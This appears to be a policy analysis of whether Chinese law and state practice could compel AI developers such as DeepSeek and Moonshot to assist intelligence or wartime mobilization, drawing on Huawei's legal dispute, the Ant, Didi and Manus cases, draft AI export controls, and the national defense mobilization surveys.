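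The May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those who had to help, but the final law refers only to organizations and citizens. Tanner thought the drafters had softened the text under pressure, though he doubted that the change would bring foreign businesses much relief. But *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson 2025), a brief from Sweden's National China Centre, argues that the drafters deliberately chose the general word to cover every kind of organization. The National Security Law supports Carlsson's reading. Its Article 11 lists enterprises and then refers to "all other social organizations", so Chinese drafters evidently count a company as an organization, and Moonshot would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that it isn't one.

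Gu Bin, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, defended the law in the Financial Times. He accepted that Article 7 obliges citizens to support intelligence work but wrote that "it does not authorize pre-emptive spying", since such work must be defensive (quoted in The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law*, 2019). Article 11 gives this some support because the task it assigns the agencies is defensive, at least on paper: collecting information about foreign-backed acts that harm China's security and interests.

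Article 2 is harder for Gu to explain. It has the agencies supply intelligence for major national decisions and includes sustainable economic and social development among the interests they protect, and neither purpose is limited to stopping foreign plots. A government that regards Taiwan's separate existence as a threat to national unity can also call many kinds of action defensive. If state security asked Z.AI to help find foreign hackers in Chinese networks, Tanner and Gu could both call that defense. If it asked for help breaking into a Taiwanese ministry, Tanner would call it offense, but Beijing could still describe it as protecting national unity, so Gu's distinction would do little to help Z.AI refuse.

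Some of the law's critics also overstate their case. The Diplomat took Gu to be admitting that Chinese citizens have to spy on one another, which goes well beyond what Gu wrote. The Jamestown Foundation describes Article 7 as prohibiting companies from withholding data from intelligence agencies. The article mentions neither data nor withholding, though the description may be a fair prediction of what would happen to a company that tried to withhold data.

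### Huawei's legal opinion and its critics

In May 2018 Huawei submitted a 37-page legal opinion by Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator. The FCC was considering whether to bar subsidies for buying Huawei's equipment. Huawei later told the British parliament that Clifford Chance, a London law firm, had reviewed the opinion. Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but said it was not authorized to advise on Chinese law.

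*Lawfare by proxy*, published by Sinopsis, a Czech group that studies China, objects that Chen Jihong, one of the opinion's two authors, was a party member whom a lawyers' body had honoured as such. It also points out that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment or prison. These are good reasons not to call the opinion independent, but they do not show that its reasoning is wrong. Yang's article sets out four of the opinion's claims with replies from other lawyers.

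Zhong Lun began by claiming that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a customer's equipment. This is correct as a reading of the laws' wording. In The Strategist, Samantha Hoffman and Elsa Kania accepted that Huawei might be technically right, though they thought agencies could use the broad wording to justify a great deal. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the larger question of what cooperation does include. Article 14 allows demands for "necessary" support without listing any kinds, so the lack of a backdoor clause proves little. The law has no clause about translating documents either, but that does not imply that an agency could not ask for it.

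The firm also argued that the law protects companies' legitimate interests. Yang's counterexample is Shi Tao, a journalist whom a Chinese court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo handed over information about his emails. Yahoo surely had an interest in protecting its customers, but it complied anyway. The case predates the intelligence law, so it is evidence of how a company responded to Chinese pressure but not of how Article 8 has worked in practice.

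Zhong Lun held that the intelligence law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and staff abroad. But in an email to Reynolds, reported in *US Legal Expert*, George Washington University law professor Donald Clarke wrote that Chinese authorities can order the parent company to make its subsidiary act, and that the subsidiary has to obey its owner. Carlsson reaches much the same view from the text of the law, and adds that Chinese citizens abroad owe the duty personally. For an AI developer with an office in Singapore, foreign incorporation would therefore help only if someone there could refuse an order from the head office without losing their job.

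Zhong Lun's fourth claim was that Chinese law defines counter-espionage and anti-terrorism work clearly, so agencies can demand help only for specific goals. Yang replied that China had already interpreted national security to cover employees of charities and foreign news organizations. The 2023 revision weakened the claim further by widening the definition of espionage.

Clarke published a longer answer to Zhong Lun in March 2019. He mainly objected that the opinion treated law as a limit on the Chinese state. As quoted in the blog post *Huawei – Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, he said that China "does not recognize any limits to government power", and that officials have many ways to press a company besides prosecuting it. He told Reynolds that Chinese courts are "an arm of the state". Other academics disagreed, including Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, who gave the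 FCC a statement that, by Clarke's account, largely supported Huawei.

Huawei answered Clarke with another commissioned paper. According to Reynolds, it argued that a company ordered to install spyware could sue under the Administrative Procedure Law, and it pointed to a public database with millions of cases in which firms had asked courts for relief from official acts. Chinese companies do sue the government, but suing a city planning office is very different from suing the Ministry of State Security, and Reynolds mentions no case against the ministry. The Administrative Procedure Law also excludes "acts of state" in areas such as defense and foreign affairs, and a court could easily put foreign intelligence work in that category.

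An unnamed Chinese law firm partner told Yang that "China does not have such a litigation path", but this overstates the case for counter-espionage. Article 68 of the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law lets a company ask for a review within 60 days of a penalty or compulsory measure, and go to court within 15 days of the result. However, the company must first refuse and receive a formal decision against it, so it cannot use Article 68 to challenge an officer's informal request.

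Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, has argued that the wording of the intelligence law matters less than the lack of independent courts. The disputes over the text support this view. Nearly every limit that Huawei's lawyers found, from "in accordance with the law" to "necessary" and "legitimate interests", depends on someone outside the security services to interpret it. The courts answer to the party leadership, so a developer could not rely on them to uphold its reading of these terms, even if that reading were correct.

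Other governments also make secret demands of companies. University of Technology Sydney (2022) noted that the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had intentionally prevented full encryption of network data. But American companies have sued over secret information requests, as Tanner mentions, and Yang recalls that Microsoft won an appeal against handing over data stored in Dublin. Congress then changed the law to require such disclosure, but Microsoft had been able to refuse publicly for years and stay in business.

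If Daum is right, changing the law's text would not change much. Carlsson concludes that the intelligence law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens, who could hardly refuse before 2017 either. The Canadian analysis also finds that much of the law codified existing practice. The wording does determine which agencies can make requests and what rank of official must approve them, which would matter to an engineer who wanted to know whether an officer was entitled to see files.

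### Warnings from foreign governments

Foreign governments have relied heavily on these laws. Using the Czech cybersecurity agency's December 2018 warning about Huawei as an example, Sinopsis says that it is simpler to cite a published statute than to explain how the party exercises power, and that a public document can cite a statute but not secret intelligence about actual incidents. Article 7 is therefore convenient evidence, but a warning that cites it can look as if it rests on the law when the agency issuing it had other reasons.

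The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), which barred American telecom subsidies from being spent on Huawei equipment, contains one of the more careful official readings of the law. It notes that Article 7 has no apparent limit on the type of help, that the law does not define "organization", and that nothing confines the law to Chinese territory. It therefore concludes that the law could "reasonably permit" Beijing to compel Huawei's American subsidiary. The order mistakenly cites Article 11 for intelligence work abroad, when the relevant words are in Article 10.

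The FCC was deciding where subsidies should go, so it did not need to show that Beijing had ever compelled Huawei. It held that the legal risk counted against the company even if a milder reading of Chinese law was possible. It also cited Huawei's links to the party and army, security flaws in its products, and classified material. A regulator can reasonably cut off a subsidy on those grounds, but the order is much weaker as evidence that companies actually receive such demands.

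*Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 notice from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the laws one by one for American businesses. It warns that the intelligence law may force their Chinese employees to assist the agencies. It also says the Cybersecurity Law requires that data stored in China be accessible to intelligence services, which is blunter than Article 28. The notice carries a disclaimer that readers should not rely on it for legal analysis. It also warns that 2021 rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly, which may give the state a chance to exploit them. This warning has become more relevant to AI developers because AI models now find such flaws in large numbers.

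The Cipher Brief opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) links the law to Australia's 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE in its 5G networks, a similar Swedish ban in 2020, India's ban on TikTok that year, and the closure of a Chinese-owned hotel beside a Swiss airbase. It concedes that the law was hardly the only reason for the scrutiny. The link to India's ban is especially weak because the ban came two weeks after a deadly clash on the Chinese border. In April 2024, the United States passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose its American market. The courts that heard challenges to that law accepted the government's predictions about what Beijing might do.

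China's government denies that it makes such demands. Zhang Yesui, then a vice foreign minister, said in 2019 that organizations had to assist intelligence work but that China asks its companies to obey local law when abroad. Huawei's rebuttal quoted Li Keqiang, then premier, saying that China "did not and will not ask Chinese companies to spy on other countries". Neither statement changed the law, so a company that received a secret request could not have relied on them.

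A warning based only on the law's text also applies equally to every Chinese company, since Article 7 covers a furniture maker as much as DeepSeek. To judge the risk from a particular developer, a foreign government would have to look at what the company holds that an agency might want, where the company keeps it, and whether anyone outside China could notice a transfer.

### No public case under Article 7

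No public case shows a company refusing a request under Article 7, or an agency or court punishing one for refusing. Yang found no public example of a company resisting Beijing over such requests, apart from those that left China. Google, the best-known of these, closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after the government pressed it to censor results. The FCC observed that a company headquartered in China could hardly do the same. Zhong Lun's spokesperson considered the lack of precedent normal because such cases are rare.

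There is no documented case of an agency using Article 7 to make a company hand something over. Since 2020, the state has intervened in technology firms without publicly invoking the article. The University of Technology Sydney called the spying claims against Huawei vague and poorly substantiated.

We can infer little from this silence, because Article 7 requires those who help to keep it secret and Article 29 punishes leaks. Outsiders would see roughly what they see now whether agencies used Article 7 every week or had never used it, perhaps because a phone call was enough. A refusal might be a little easier to detect, since an executive could disappear from public view or a company could suddenly lose a licence, but the government would probably give some other reason.

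Nigel Cory (2026) told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that China has no transparency rule requiring disclosure when the state takes data, and no independent court to review the taking. He also said that the state faces no constraint equivalent to those on companies. Here Cory overlooks the approval rules in the counter-espionage and data laws, although the public cannot see whether officials follow them. Without a leaked demand or an account from a former employee, outsiders cannot count the requests that Chinese AI developers receive.

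## How the state has directed technology firms without declaring an emergency, 2020 to 2026

Outsiders cannot count secret requests, but Chinese officials have also intervened in technology firms publicly. Between 2020 and 2026 they halted what would have been the world's largest share offering, had a ride-hailing company's apps removed from app stores, and ordered Meta to undo its purchase of an AI startup. They did this without defense mobilization, so the cases give some indication of what a mobilization order would add.

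| Case | Instrument | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies, early 2020 | State Council notice, city requisition orders | One city gave up wrongly seized masks after four days | Strong: published notices and punishments |
| Ant Group, November 2020 | Stock exchange notice | Complied the same day | Strong on the act, weaker on who decided |
| Didi, 2021–2022 | Informal advice, then a security review, app removals and a fine | Ignored the advice, then left New York within a year | Strong, though some findings are secret |
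| State stakes in platforms, 2021–2023 | Share purchases with special rights | Some firms bargained over who would hold the shares | Company documents for ByteDance, mostly unnamed sources for others |
| Chip purchases, 2025 | No published order | Firms stopped testing one Nvidia chip | Unnamed sources |
| AI staff travel, 2025–2026 | No published rule | Staff handed in passports | Unnamed sources |
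| Manus, 2026 | Foreign-investment review, exit bans | The sale had closed before the order came | Strong: official order, but no reasons given |
| AI export controls, October 2026 | Draft list, registration rule | Too early to tell | Strong: published draft |

### Covid requisitions in 2020

The Covid response comes closest to a mobilization, because the state told a whole industry what to make and decided who got it. It also involved a declared civilian emergency. According to The China Story's *The legal basis of China's COVID-19 response*, every mainland province announced the highest public-health alert between 23 and 29 January 2020. The alerts gave local governments extra powers under the laws on emergencies and infectious disease.

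On 29 January the General Office of the State Council (2020) sent the provinces an urgent notice requiring them to get makers of N95 masks, protective suits, goggles and certain drugs back to work, and to help these firms find staff, materials and money. A central group would allocate the output, and local governments could not withhold any of it "in any name". The group also put its own supervisors inside key manufacturers to track where the goods went and pass on the firms' problems. Manufacturers had to report their capacity, output and stocks.

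The notice kept product standards in place. It directed manufacturers to strengthen quality control and the supervisors to help enforce it, presumably because hospitals can't use leaky masks. An order to speed up production can therefore preserve safety checks if its drafters see why they matter. The need for such checks would be less obvious with an AI model, which can seem to work well without safety testing.

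Four days later, the health bureau of Dali, a city in Yunnan province, served a requisition notice on a logistics company that was carrying 598 boxes of masks through the area to Chongqing. *Dali apologizes for requisition of Chongqing masks* (Tan, 2020) reports that Chongqing, which had 389 confirmed cases to Dali's eight, asked for the masks back the next day and that Dali refused. The province then intervened, and by 6 February Dali had apologized, agreed to return the 331 boxes it still had and paid 990,300 yuan (about $141,000) for the rest. The health bureau's director lost his job. Later that month the province also removed the city's party chief, mayor and a deputy mayor, according to Xinhua's *Yunnan punishes officials over mask requisition amid epidemic fight* (2020).

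Dali had the power to requisition some goods, but not the ones it took. The legal scholar Zhao Peng explained that a county-level government can requisition goods only within its own area, and only the State Council can take goods in transit between regions. Provincial officials and party disciplinary inspectors corrected the mistake, with no reported involvement by a court. They had a strong reason to act because the victim was another city government and the case had caused public outrage. A private company might wait longer to get back servers that a city government had taken.

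Customs officers in Shenyang also held 100,000 masks meant for Qingdao, according to CCAS, an Indian research group that follows China. Qingdao then drafted a notice saying it would hold masks Shenyang had bought from Korea, "following the reciprocal principle".

On 11 February the city legislatures of Guangzhou and Shenzhen passed decisions letting their governments take over private buildings, vehicles and equipment, and order companies to produce supplies. Hong Kong Free Press (2020) called this the first such use of emergency powers since China's property law of 2007, although Dali had claimed a legal right to requisition nine days before. If Zhao was right that national law already allowed local requisition, the two cities gained reassurance more than new authority. The Guangzhou decision required written orders, registration, compensation and early return where possible. Local commentators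 quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Guangdong Passes Emergency Law Allowing Seizure of Private Property, Goods* still feared officially approved looting.

### Ant and Didi

Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, at a value of roughly $310 billion. Fortune (2020) reported that the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ant's co-founder, Jack Ma, on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the offering the next day. According to Shi (2020), the exchange said changes in financial regulation might leave Ant unable to meet the listing or disclosure requirements.

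Ant gave in within hours, apologizing to investors and postponing the Hong Kong half of the listing too. Earlier that day, Ant had still been confirming guests for its celebration party (McGregor 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*).

The exchange could point to a real regulatory change. The day before the suspension, the authorities had published draft rules that would make companies like Ant put more of their own money behind the loans they arranged. But about a week before that, Ma had compared Chinese banks to pawn shops in a speech. *How Didi’s data debacle doomed China’s love affair with Wall Street* (Chandler, McGregor and Barrett, 2021) reports that Xi personally stopped the offering. The exchange's notice is firm evidence of what happened, but not of whether the main reason was financial risk or Ma's speech.

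In the weeks before Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, listed in New York in 2021, the Cyberspace Administration raised concerns about its network security and mapping data and advised it to wait until it had reviewed them. Didi treated the advice as optional and went ahead. The agency had no formal power over foreign listings and had never stopped one. Didi says it received no explicit warning. The analyst Thomas Gatley told Chandler and colleagues that the company feared a delayed listing would never happen, and that its senior managers had just received $3 billion in stock options.

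Didi raised $4.4 billion on 30 June. Two days later the agency opened an investigation and ordered the company to stop registering new users, and two days after that it told app stores to remove the main app. Didi's shares lost about 30 percent in two trading days. In all, 25 apps were removed, according to the Irish Times' *China’s Didi plans to delist from New York months after debut*. In July 2022 the agency fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The company "fully accepted" the decision, according to Che and Feng's *China fines Didi Global US$1.2 billion, ends year-long probe* (2022).

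Didi's fine was about 16,000 times the 500,000 yuan that the Data Security Law sets for refusing to hand data to the security services. Regulators could impose a fine this large because the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual revenue. Both laws took effect after the investigation had begun. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) shows in translation that the agency justified using them by finding that Didi's violations had continued.

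The agency also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and evading supervision, but kept the details secret on national security grounds. Its published findings are specific, down to a count of 167 million precise location records, but outsiders cannot check whether Didi defied a particular instruction. Angela Zhang, a law professor in Hong Kong, thought Didi might have underestimated the agency because there were no public precedents. After July 2021, other companies had Didi's case as a precedent and probably understood the risk.

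### One percent stakes and party cells

The crackdown of 2020 and 2021 frightened foreign investors, and as the economy weakened, Beijing turned to a less damaging method. State bodies bought small stakes, often 1 percent, in the Chinese subsidiaries of big platforms. The Irish Times (2023), carrying a Financial Times investigation, called these stakes "golden shares" because they come with special rights. In April 2021, a state-backed shareholder paid 2 million yuan for 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit.

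The shareholder could name one of the unit's three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, an official from the Cyberspace Administration. The company's charter gave Wu a say over strategy, investment, mergers, profits and the pay of the top three executives. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters, but not on content. The company needed Wu's approval to appoint or dismiss the editor in chief, who oversees censorship. Wu could also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair. At an AI developer, a director with similar rights could decide what a chatbot may discuss but have little interest in whether it helps someone make a weapon.

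Platforms bargained over these deals. Tencent wanted a government body from its home city, Shenzhen, to hold the shares instead of the Beijing fund that had invested in Alibaba and ByteDance units. The video site Bilibili wanted a Shanghai body. Both had apparently accepted that a state body would sit on the board and were arguing about which one. ByteDance said its Chinese unit had no say in its global business.

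State money in the newer AI companies looks more like ordinary investment. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by the ownership-data seller WireScreen, traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies. None of them appears on the company's share register, and the largest is the national pension fund. A national AI fund held 0.28 percent of DeepSeek in August 2026. The Wire China puts that fund's starting capital at 60 billion yuan. Under the reported terms of DeepSeek's first outside funding round, the fund was the only new investor with voting rights, but Liang Wenfeng could easily outvote it.

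Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, argue that foreign accounts exaggerate how much Beijing commands AI firms. They studied corporate charters, procurement contracts and policy documents from firms such as Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek. The state usually held minority stakes and left daily management to the founders, while local governments used subsidies and tax breaks to win firms over. Companies also helped shape the rules that applied to them. The ByteDance charter partly fits this pattern, since the state kept control over content and left much of the rest to the company. But public documents do not capture every channel of influence, as Cheng and Lim acknowledge, and a charter would not record a phone call from a ministry, for example.

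The party has its own cells inside companies. Chinese private firms had 1.6 million of them by 2023, according to official figures cited by von Carnap, a researcher at the University of Trier. Experts estimate that close to 100 percent of technology firms have one. These figures don't show what the cells do, which might be organizing study sessions and charity drives or carrying instructions to the chief executive. The published accounts of Ant and Didi describe actions by regulators, an exchange and possibly Xi himself, but don't trace any order through a party cell. WireScreen also found only seven party members on a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, mostly officials and laboratory directors.

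### AI engineers, chips and a foreign takeover

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Fortune (2026) points out that Beijing has long held the passports of academics and managers at state companies, so applying limits to private firms was new. It was unclear whether seniority or role decided who needed permission.

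The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers collecting the passports themselves. It dates the practice at DeepSeek to early 2026, but The Information had reported something similar there in March 2025. The 2026 accounts rest on the same Bloomberg story, so they count as one piece of evidence. If that story is right, the companies enforced an unpublished rule, and their engineers would have had no written decision to appeal.

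The clearest AI case is Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. It was founded in China, moved to Singapore in July 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* records that Chinese officials opened a security review in January 2026. In March they barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the sale, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

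The one-line order cited "laws and regulations", as Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, but did not explain the threat. It came after the sale had closed in December and Meta had integrated Manus's operations, so the parties had to undo the deal, or "unscramble the eggs", as the law firm O'Melveny (2026) put it. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, found it unclear how Meta could do so. Meta could return shares and contracts, but its engineers would still know what they had learned about the product.

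Beijing still had power over Manus after the company moved to Singapore, because two of its founders were in China. An exit ban puts pressure on a person wherever the company is registered. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders, who had seen a move abroad as a way to sell to foreign buyers.

Officials have also pressed companies not to buy certain chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told firms including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The agency published no order, but some of the firms, which had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, told their suppliers to stop.

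Getting a company to use Chinese chips proved harder. The same newspaper had reported a month earlier that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The newspaper's unnamed sources did not describe any punishment. Officials may have accepted that using Chinese hardware was not worth ending up with a worse Chinese model.

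In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official also accused it of sharing user information with the authorities and of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The US government did not publish the intelligence behind the claims, so outsiders cannot test them. Even if they are true, "willingly" suggests that DeepSeek cooperated without compulsion, which would make the case poor evidence that the state can compel companies.

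### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the licensing rules.

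The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data. They also cover AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defense or core government work. The draft applies when models that contain restricted technology are deployed abroad, but foreigners could still use such models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model running elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports an exemption for technology already made public through open-source releases or papers.

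Moonshot could therefore go on selling access to its models from servers in China, and the exemption should cover what it has already published. It might need a licence to install an unreleased model in a Malaysian data centre. The draft would tend to keep the most valuable model weights in China, where officials can more easily demand or requisition them. No source suggests this was the purpose. The commerce ministry presented the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

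Beijing has used such controls in a single deal before. In 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business under pressure from Washington, the government announced new limits on AI exports. McGregor notes that the limits immediately made the app less valuable to American buyers. The new draft covers far more than one deal. A separate rule requiring companies to register exports in advance took effect the day the ministries published the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

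### Is emergency law redundant?

If officials can do all this in peacetime, a mobilization law might add nothing. *Is There a Law in China Similar to the US Defense Production Act* (2020), by the American law firm Haynes Boone, came close to this view during the pandemic. It found that China had no equivalent of the 1950 US law that lets the government put its own orders ahead of a manufacturer's other customers, but that administrative notices could have much the same effect. A mobilization law might also be redundant because officials have enforced orders that had no legal force. According to The China Story, many Covid orders came from temporary local headquarters that had no authority to make binding rules.

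The opposing view, close to that of the Beijing think tank Dong Fang Hong, is that emergency law adds scale, speed and legal cover. The Ant and Didi cases suggest that it isn't needed for speed. Regulators stopped Ant's listing within a day of summoning Ma and acted against Didi two days after it listed. A mobilization order that first had to go through the Standing Committee could hardly have been quicker. The Manus case took much longer, about four months from the start of the review to the order, but nothing suggests that a lack of legal power caused the delay.

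These cases are limited evidence of what the state could make AI companies do in a war, because in nearly all of them officials told a company not to do something, such as list its shares, sell itself, buy a chip or let staff travel. Such orders are easy to enforce, often without the company's help. An exchange can refuse to list the shares, an app store can remove the app and a border guard can turn back the founder. In a war, the state would want AI companies to do new work, such as adapting a model for the army. The mask notice is the best example of an order to produce, but it went to factories that already knew how to make masks, and officials helped them find workers and money. The attempt to have DeepSeek train on Huawei chips is closer to what a wartime planner might ask of an AI developer, and it failed because of technical problems that a law could not have fixed.

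A stronger argument for a mobilization law is the scale of demand in a crisis. Regulators dealt with Ant, Didi and Manus one at a time, and in each case it was clear who was in charge. When every city needed masks at once, local governments seized each other's shipments. A war could set ministries, provinces and army units competing for the same AI chips. A mobilization law would give them a common procedure but would not guarantee that they followed it. The city of Dali seized masks four days after the State Council had told local governments not to withhold key supplies, and it backed down only when the province stepped in.

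Legal protection matters more to the people carrying out orders than to the national leadership. After Dali, a mayor who wanted to take over a data centre would have good reason to ask for written authority first. Companies might want it too. Haynes Boone points out that the American law protects manufacturers from liability when a government order makes them miss earlier deadlines. If Alibaba cut off a cloud customer to free up chips for the army, a formal mobilization order would help it defend against a breach-of-contract claim. An order given by phone would be much harder to prove in court, especially a foreign one.

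The state restrained itself towards these companies mainly for economic reasons rather than for lack of legal power. Beijing moved from large fines to small shareholdings when the economy was weak and foreign investors were nervous. Its draft export controls do not cover the sale of AI services abroad, and it apparently let DeepSeek return to Nvidia chips when the alternative did not work. Some of these economic reasons would disappear in a war over Taiwan, because foreign investors would probably already be leaving and sanctions might have closed the overseas markets that Beijing had been trying to protect.

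## Preparing civilian technology for mobilization, 2019 to 2026

If ministries and army units all wanted the same AI chips in a war, the government would need to know where the chips were, who was using them and which official could order their release. Since 2019 China has been rebuilding the offices and records meant to provide this information. Most of this work is taking inventory and filling in forms. It requires no mobilization order, and it will largely determine how much of their legal power officials could use.

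### From the army to the planners

For years the army did most of the mobilization work. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, blames civilian officials for neglecting it in favor of economic growth. Thorne, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, also describes a tangled chain of command, nicknamed "the military above, the people below", in which mobilization offices inside local government departments answered to national offices under the Central Military Commission, an arrangement that violated the constitution.

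The mobilization system had also moved away from preparing for war. From the mid-2000s, it mostly subsidized economic development and handled domestic emergencies, and little of that work had wartime value, according to *China's Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System* (Richter and Wang, 2025).

*China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in the state-backed Global Times, gives the official chronology of the reform. The party's Central Committee decided on it in 2019. In October 2021 the Standing Committee suspended the parts of the 2010 law and several related laws that set out who ran mobilization, and promised to revise them once the new arrangements were ready. This allowed the reform to start years before the 2010 law was revised.

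The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then set up a defense mobilization department. From late 2022, provinces, cities and counties opened matching offices under their own planning commissions, often run by the commission's director or a deputy director. Many of the new offices grew out of civil air defense offices, which look after shelters and sirens. Each handles daily business through a joint office with the mobilization staff of the local military command.

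For an AI company, the reform means that the same bureaucracy now steers investment in data centres and prepares to mobilize them. It may review Alibaba's plans for a new site and later record that site as a wartime resource.

*National Defense Mobilization* (Chang 2024) finds that the army's guiding role over civilian agencies seems to have grown even as local governments took over administrative work from it. The revised law of 2026 codifies the new division of duties, China Daily reported.

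Richter and Wang expect the planning agency to struggle because it also has to revive the economy. A local planner whose career depends on growth has little reason to make a company keep capacity idle for a war that may not happen. According to Thorne, officials in March 2024 were still trying to get the full benefit of the local reforms, and it was unclear whether anyone had settled the national chain of command.

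### How a potential survey works

The army begins the survey of civilian resources that could be mobilized by setting out what it might need. Local mobilization offices coordinate the count. Statistics bureaus and other departments collect figures from companies, public institutions and social organizations once a year, with monthly and occasional updates. Officials turn the results into reports for commanders on what is available, how much and in what condition.

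A draft of the army's index for these surveys appeared online in May 2021. It is 677 pages long. Thorne (2022), in *Inside China's National Defense Mobilization Reform*, counts more than 3,500 items in the draft, in nine classes ranging from foodstuffs to overseas ports. The final version has more than 4,400 items. Much of the document consists of blank spreadsheets, one for each kind of resource.

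AI has its own heading in a class called "emerging domains", which covers 58 kinds of resource. The items that Thorne translated include large data centres, cybersecurity companies, robots, control systems for unmanned vehicles, and products that interpret images, language and faces. The draft came out about 18 months before ChatGPT, and that last item is probably its closest equivalent to a chatbot.

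The index also lists the agencies that hold the data on each item. For large data centres, these are the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A developer might therefore be in the survey without having filled in a form. The Cyberspace Administration already has the registration files of public chatbots, though there is no public evidence that it shares them with mobilization offices.

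Even with the regulators' help, officials would find AI hard to count. *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a Taiwanese study by 王綉雯 (Wang Hsiu-wen) of how China brings civilian AI into its military, cites a Chinese institute's figures of 1,509 large models released by 360 Chinese companies, and more than 5,100 AI firms in the country, as of July 2025. An annual count would miss several generations of models, but it would work better for data centres because they don't move.

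The surveys have a poor record. As recently as 2022, Chinese military media complained that some organizations illegally withheld information to protect their own interests, that unskilled staff collected the data, and that officials treated the exercise as a formality. Soldiers and civilians also described the same goods differently, so units could ask for one thing and get another. This could easily happen with computing power, where a unit that requested 500 AI servers might get machines that run a finished model well but cannot train a new one.

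The army's mobilization department began auditing the data in 2018 and introduced new software along with the 2021 index. Staff at one regional command could search local resources "Taobao-style", as if shopping on the Chinese online marketplace. According to the next audit, the data had gone from "rough, few, and biased" to precise and complete. But the department that designed the survey also oversaw the audits, so they were not independent. In early 2022 the databases still used incompatible standards, and in mid-2023 some counties had probably not finished installing their databases.

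### From the count to an order

In a war, each theater command, which runs operations in one region, would have its mobilization bureau collect requests from units and compare them with the survey data. Requests would then go through the provincial military command to the provincial mobilization commission, a joint body of officials and officers. If the commission approved a request, the local government would send the owner an order. Large requests that cut across regions or industries would go to the national commission first. A request for AI computing might well take that longer route, because a big developer often has chips in several provinces.

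Some firms have made arrangements in advance. Thorne's testimony describes mobilization centres in large state companies and industrial parks that keep spare production capacity, parts and half-finished goods. Beijing has also set up centres in private firms, including some in information and communications. Shanghai formed a "National Defense Mobilization Alliance" to recruit technology companies, and its garrison used the alliance to organize a maritime drone exercise in 2018. These examples involve hardware and emergency services. None involves an AI developer agreeing to reserve chips for the army, which would further reduce a supply that is already too small for developers' own work.

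The January 2026 issue of Shanghai's newsletter, *Voice of Shanghai Civil Defense*, reports on a study session that the city's mobilization office held on 19 December 2025. The head of the city's data bureau gave a lecture. Seven years after the army began its audits, officials at the session discussed the rather basic questions of where their data should come from, how to structure it and which channels to gather it through.

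The same issue describes a digital system in Changning district that won a local award. Inspectors use it on their phones to look up civil defense sites and record visits, and managers see all the sites on one map. It is useful for maintaining air-raid shelters but has little to do with converting a technology industry to war.

The newsletter's March 2026 issue describes staff in Jing'an district training with drones, 5G equipment, short-wave radios and exoskeletons. A reprinted article proposes extending the survey of mobilization potential to China's more than 360 million private cars and registering them household by household. Shanghai is one of China's main AI centres and home to MiniMax, but the local news in both issues is about shelters, sirens and rescue teams.

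### What military writers want from AI

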